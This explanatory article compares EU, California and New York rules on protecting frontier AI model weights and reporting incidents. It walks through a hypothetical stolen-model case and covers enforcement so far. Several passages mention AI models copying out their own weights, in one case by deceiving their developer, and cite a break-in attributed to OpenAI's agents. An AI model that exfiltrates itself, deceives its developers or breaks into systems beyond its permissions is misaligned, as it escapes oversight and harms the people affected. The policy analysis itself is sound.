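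Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the original text would have taken effect 90 days later. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that delayed the start to January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amendment brought the act into line with California's law, after Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

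### The three sets of rules compared

The table draws on the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the amended New York law in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A "framework" is a developer's written plan for managing severe risks.

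| Question | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Yes; enforcement began in August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Which companies? | Developers of the most capable models on the EU market; the Code applies only to signatories | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
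| What must they protect? | Weights and physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights, by methods they choose | Same as California |
| Against which attackers? | At least well-funded criminals and insiders | "Internal or external parties" | Same as California |
| What must they publish? | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Same as California |
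| What goes only to officials? | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California, plus contact details |
| How soon must they report stolen weights? | Within 5 days | Within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury | Within 72 hours, with the same condition |
| How soon must they report other incidents? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
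| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Only if the company's own expertise is inadequate | No | No |
| What is the largest fine? | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The EU rules cover smaller models than the American rules do. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

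The fines differ even more. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. An earlier version of SB 53 had allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

### Naming the attacker

The EU Code makes each signatory set a "Security Goal" that lists the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This nearly matches RAND's middle category of attacker, so signatories have to aim for something close to SL3.

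The list must also include insiders, such as the Code's examples of senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that copy their own weights to outside systems. Anthropic has signed the Code but says it does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. That position is hard to reconcile with the Code's definition, unless Anthropic can persuade the AI Office that some insiders are too sophisticated for anyone to stop.

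The Code's compulsory list of threat actors does not include states, but signatories must add any "other expected threat actors", taking into account how capable their models are. A model that could automate AI research would interest foreign governments, so a strict regulator could insist that signatories include them.

To meet the goal, signatories have to keep a register of every device and location that holds weights, which should help them find forgotten backups that would defeat confidential computing. They also have to encrypt stored weights, check the backgrounds of people who might get access, and test their staff's integrity from time to time. The Code recommends confidential computing "as appropriate". Signatories may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. Models less capable than one anybody can download are exempt, which is sensible because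 a thief would gain little from them.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security for model weights, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it protects them only from amateurs. The developer has to publish how it "approaches" the protection of its weights, and in New York it will have to describe "in detail" how it "handles" this. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans.

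However, the developer must then do what it has announced. Both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can lower their standards at any time as long as they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

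### A stolen model under each law

Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, a large American developer discovers that hackers working for a foreign government have copied the weights of one of its unreleased models. Nobody has been hurt. The developer has signed the EU Code, and both state laws apply to it.

Under the Code, the developer has to tell the AI Office by Saturday, February 6. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day deadline. The first report covers when and how the theft happened, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until it has taken corrective measures, and a final report within 60 days after that.

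Even in Europe, a developer might find reasons not to report. The five-day limit is in the Code. The act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay" and defines those incidents by their harm, such as a death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. A theft that has not yet caused such harm may not count, so a developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it owed no report. A developer could also argue that the rules do not cover a model it never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2. The Code covers development before a model goes on sale, but much of the paperwork is due only when the model reaches the market.

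California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The 24-hour reporting rule for immediate danger also applies only to critical safety incidents. Read literally, the law would not require a developer to report a theft even if the developer learned that the thieves planned to use the model in an attack the next day.

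New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply either, because the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) contains the same injury condition. But both states could require a report if the model had copied out its own weights by deceiving the developer, because such deception is reportable even without injury if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that in June a criminal group gets the stolen model and uses it to help plan an attack in which somebody dies. California would require the developer to report this within 15 days of discovering it, and New York within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. New York's wording is stricter because a developer can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. But the group would be running the model on its own machines, so the developer may never find out that the model was involved.

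The injury condition keeps trivial cases away from officials. The definition covers "unauthorized access" to weights as well as theft, so without the condition a company might have to report an employee who opened the wrong folder. A rule limited to the copying of weights would also exclude that case, but would still cover the theft of an entire model.

Employees might report problems that their company doesn't have to disclose. SB 53 protects staff who manage catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk, or about a violation of the law. The final version of New York's RAISE Act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

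The public would probably not hear about the February theft from officials. The developer's report to the AI Office would be confidential, and neither state would have received a report to summarise. People would learn of it only if the developer announced it, somebody leaked it or another law required disclosure, as securities rules might for a publicly traded company.

### What officials have done so far

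The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could take an unsafe product off the market, but it would not stop someone who had stolen the model's weights from using them.

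By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It doesn't appear to have fined any developer under these rules. It has few people to check what developers tell it, as the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

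OpenAI has filed a serious-incident report with the EU, though the EU AI Act may not have required it (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Under the Code, OpenAI would have had five days to report the break-in after realising that its agents were responsible, which made the deadline July 25.

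California has not announced any penalty under SB 53. Its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in seeks $2,500 per violation, a figure that does not come from SB 53, so the case seems to rest at least partly on other laws. OpenAI may have reported the break-in to California as a critical safety incident, but such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of the incidents it reviews. The summaries must be anonymous and combine information from several incidents. This will be difficult if there are only one or two, because so few companies are large enough to have SB 53's main duties that readers might guess which one was involved. The office may publish little more than the number of incidents.

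New York opened a registration portal for large AI developers on November 10, and they have until January 1 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state will publish a list of developers that register and can fine those that don't $1,000 a day. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, the RAISE Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York's annual summaries of incidents will begin in 2028.

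OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before SB 53 required it. The main change is that California can now penalise a developer for failing to follow its framework.

### Who gets to see the redacted parts?

California and New York both let developers redact whatever is "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), is worded almost identically to California's. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original for five years.

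Some details, such as what sets off an alarm, have to stay secret. If redactions were banned, companies would probably write vaguer frameworks, which would leave officials as well as the public with less information.

Information about a security weakness is more useful to a thief than information about a strength, so developers can most easily justify redacting details of their worst defences. For example, a developer that has forgotten to protect one of its data centres has a good security reason to conceal this. If a developer redacted caveats in its framework, as Anthropic did in its August risk report, SB 53 would require it to explain what type of information it had removed, but readers still couldn't tell how serious the caveats were.

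The EU handles this better by giving officials the full text. Signatories send the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of approving it, and a complete report on each model by about the time it goes on sale. They can omit material from the model report only if a national security law requires it. In the report, the company has to explain how its defences meet its Security Goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. European officials should therefore have OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of how their security compares with RAND's levels, while the public has had to rely on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

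SB 53 does not require developers to send California an unredacted framework. The attorney general could demand one in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules that require developers to send it their frameworks. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review them, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). The centre's researchers could judge a developer's security much better if those rules covered the redacted parts.

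A regulator that holds detailed descriptions of several developers' defences is an attractive target for the foreign spies those developers fear. California avoids that risk by leaving the originals with the companies. Inspectors could get most of the benefit of the EU's approach by reading the most sensitive pages at the company and taking no copies.

The public also needs less detail than officials do. A developer could publish the classes of attacker it aims to stop without explaining how it stops them. The EU Code requires developers to choose these classes but does not clearly require them to publish their choice.

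### Should the law require outside audits?

The draft of SB 53 analysed by a California State Assembly committee would have required annual audits by an outside party from 2030, a delay intended to give an auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Earlier drafts of New York's law also required audits, but the final law does not, according to MultiState.

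The best argument for compulsory audits is that the bans on false statements are hard to enforce without them. If a developer says that two people must approve all access to its weights, outsiders can't tell whether this is true without an audit. Officials would probably discover a lie only after a theft or from a whistleblower.

Compulsory audits would also make it easier for companies to be candid, because a company that disclosed a weakness wouldn't stand out if every developer had to publish the same kind of summary. Edelman found that privacy seals attracted websites with something to hide. This would be less of a problem with compulsory audits because developers couldn't choose whether to take part. They might still look for a lenient auditor, so it would be better for the regulator to assign one.

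The shortage of qualified auditors is a serious objection to requiring audits, especially at the two most demanding levels, which Brundage and colleagues did not consider feasible in January 2026. A rushed requirement could produce superficial audits that make weak security appear officially approved. Auditors would also need detailed knowledge of a developer's defences, which spies could then try to steal from the auditors as well as from the developer.

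Cost is a much weaker objection. A second-level audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer with $500 million, the smallest size to which the states' main duties apply. But California can fine a developer at most $1 million for one violation, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine.

The shortage of specialists favors starting with modest audits over waiting until 2030, because few firms will train people for a service that nobody has to buy. A second-level audit would miss deliberate concealment, but it could catch a missing password or an unrecorded copy of the weights.

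In California and New York, auditors would have little to check beyond whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a company that had promised to defend only against amateur attackers could pass. The EU could start audits sooner because its Code already sets a minimum for auditors to test against. But the Code requires outside security reviews only if a company judges its own expertise inadequate, which a large developer with a well-paid security team is unlikely to do.
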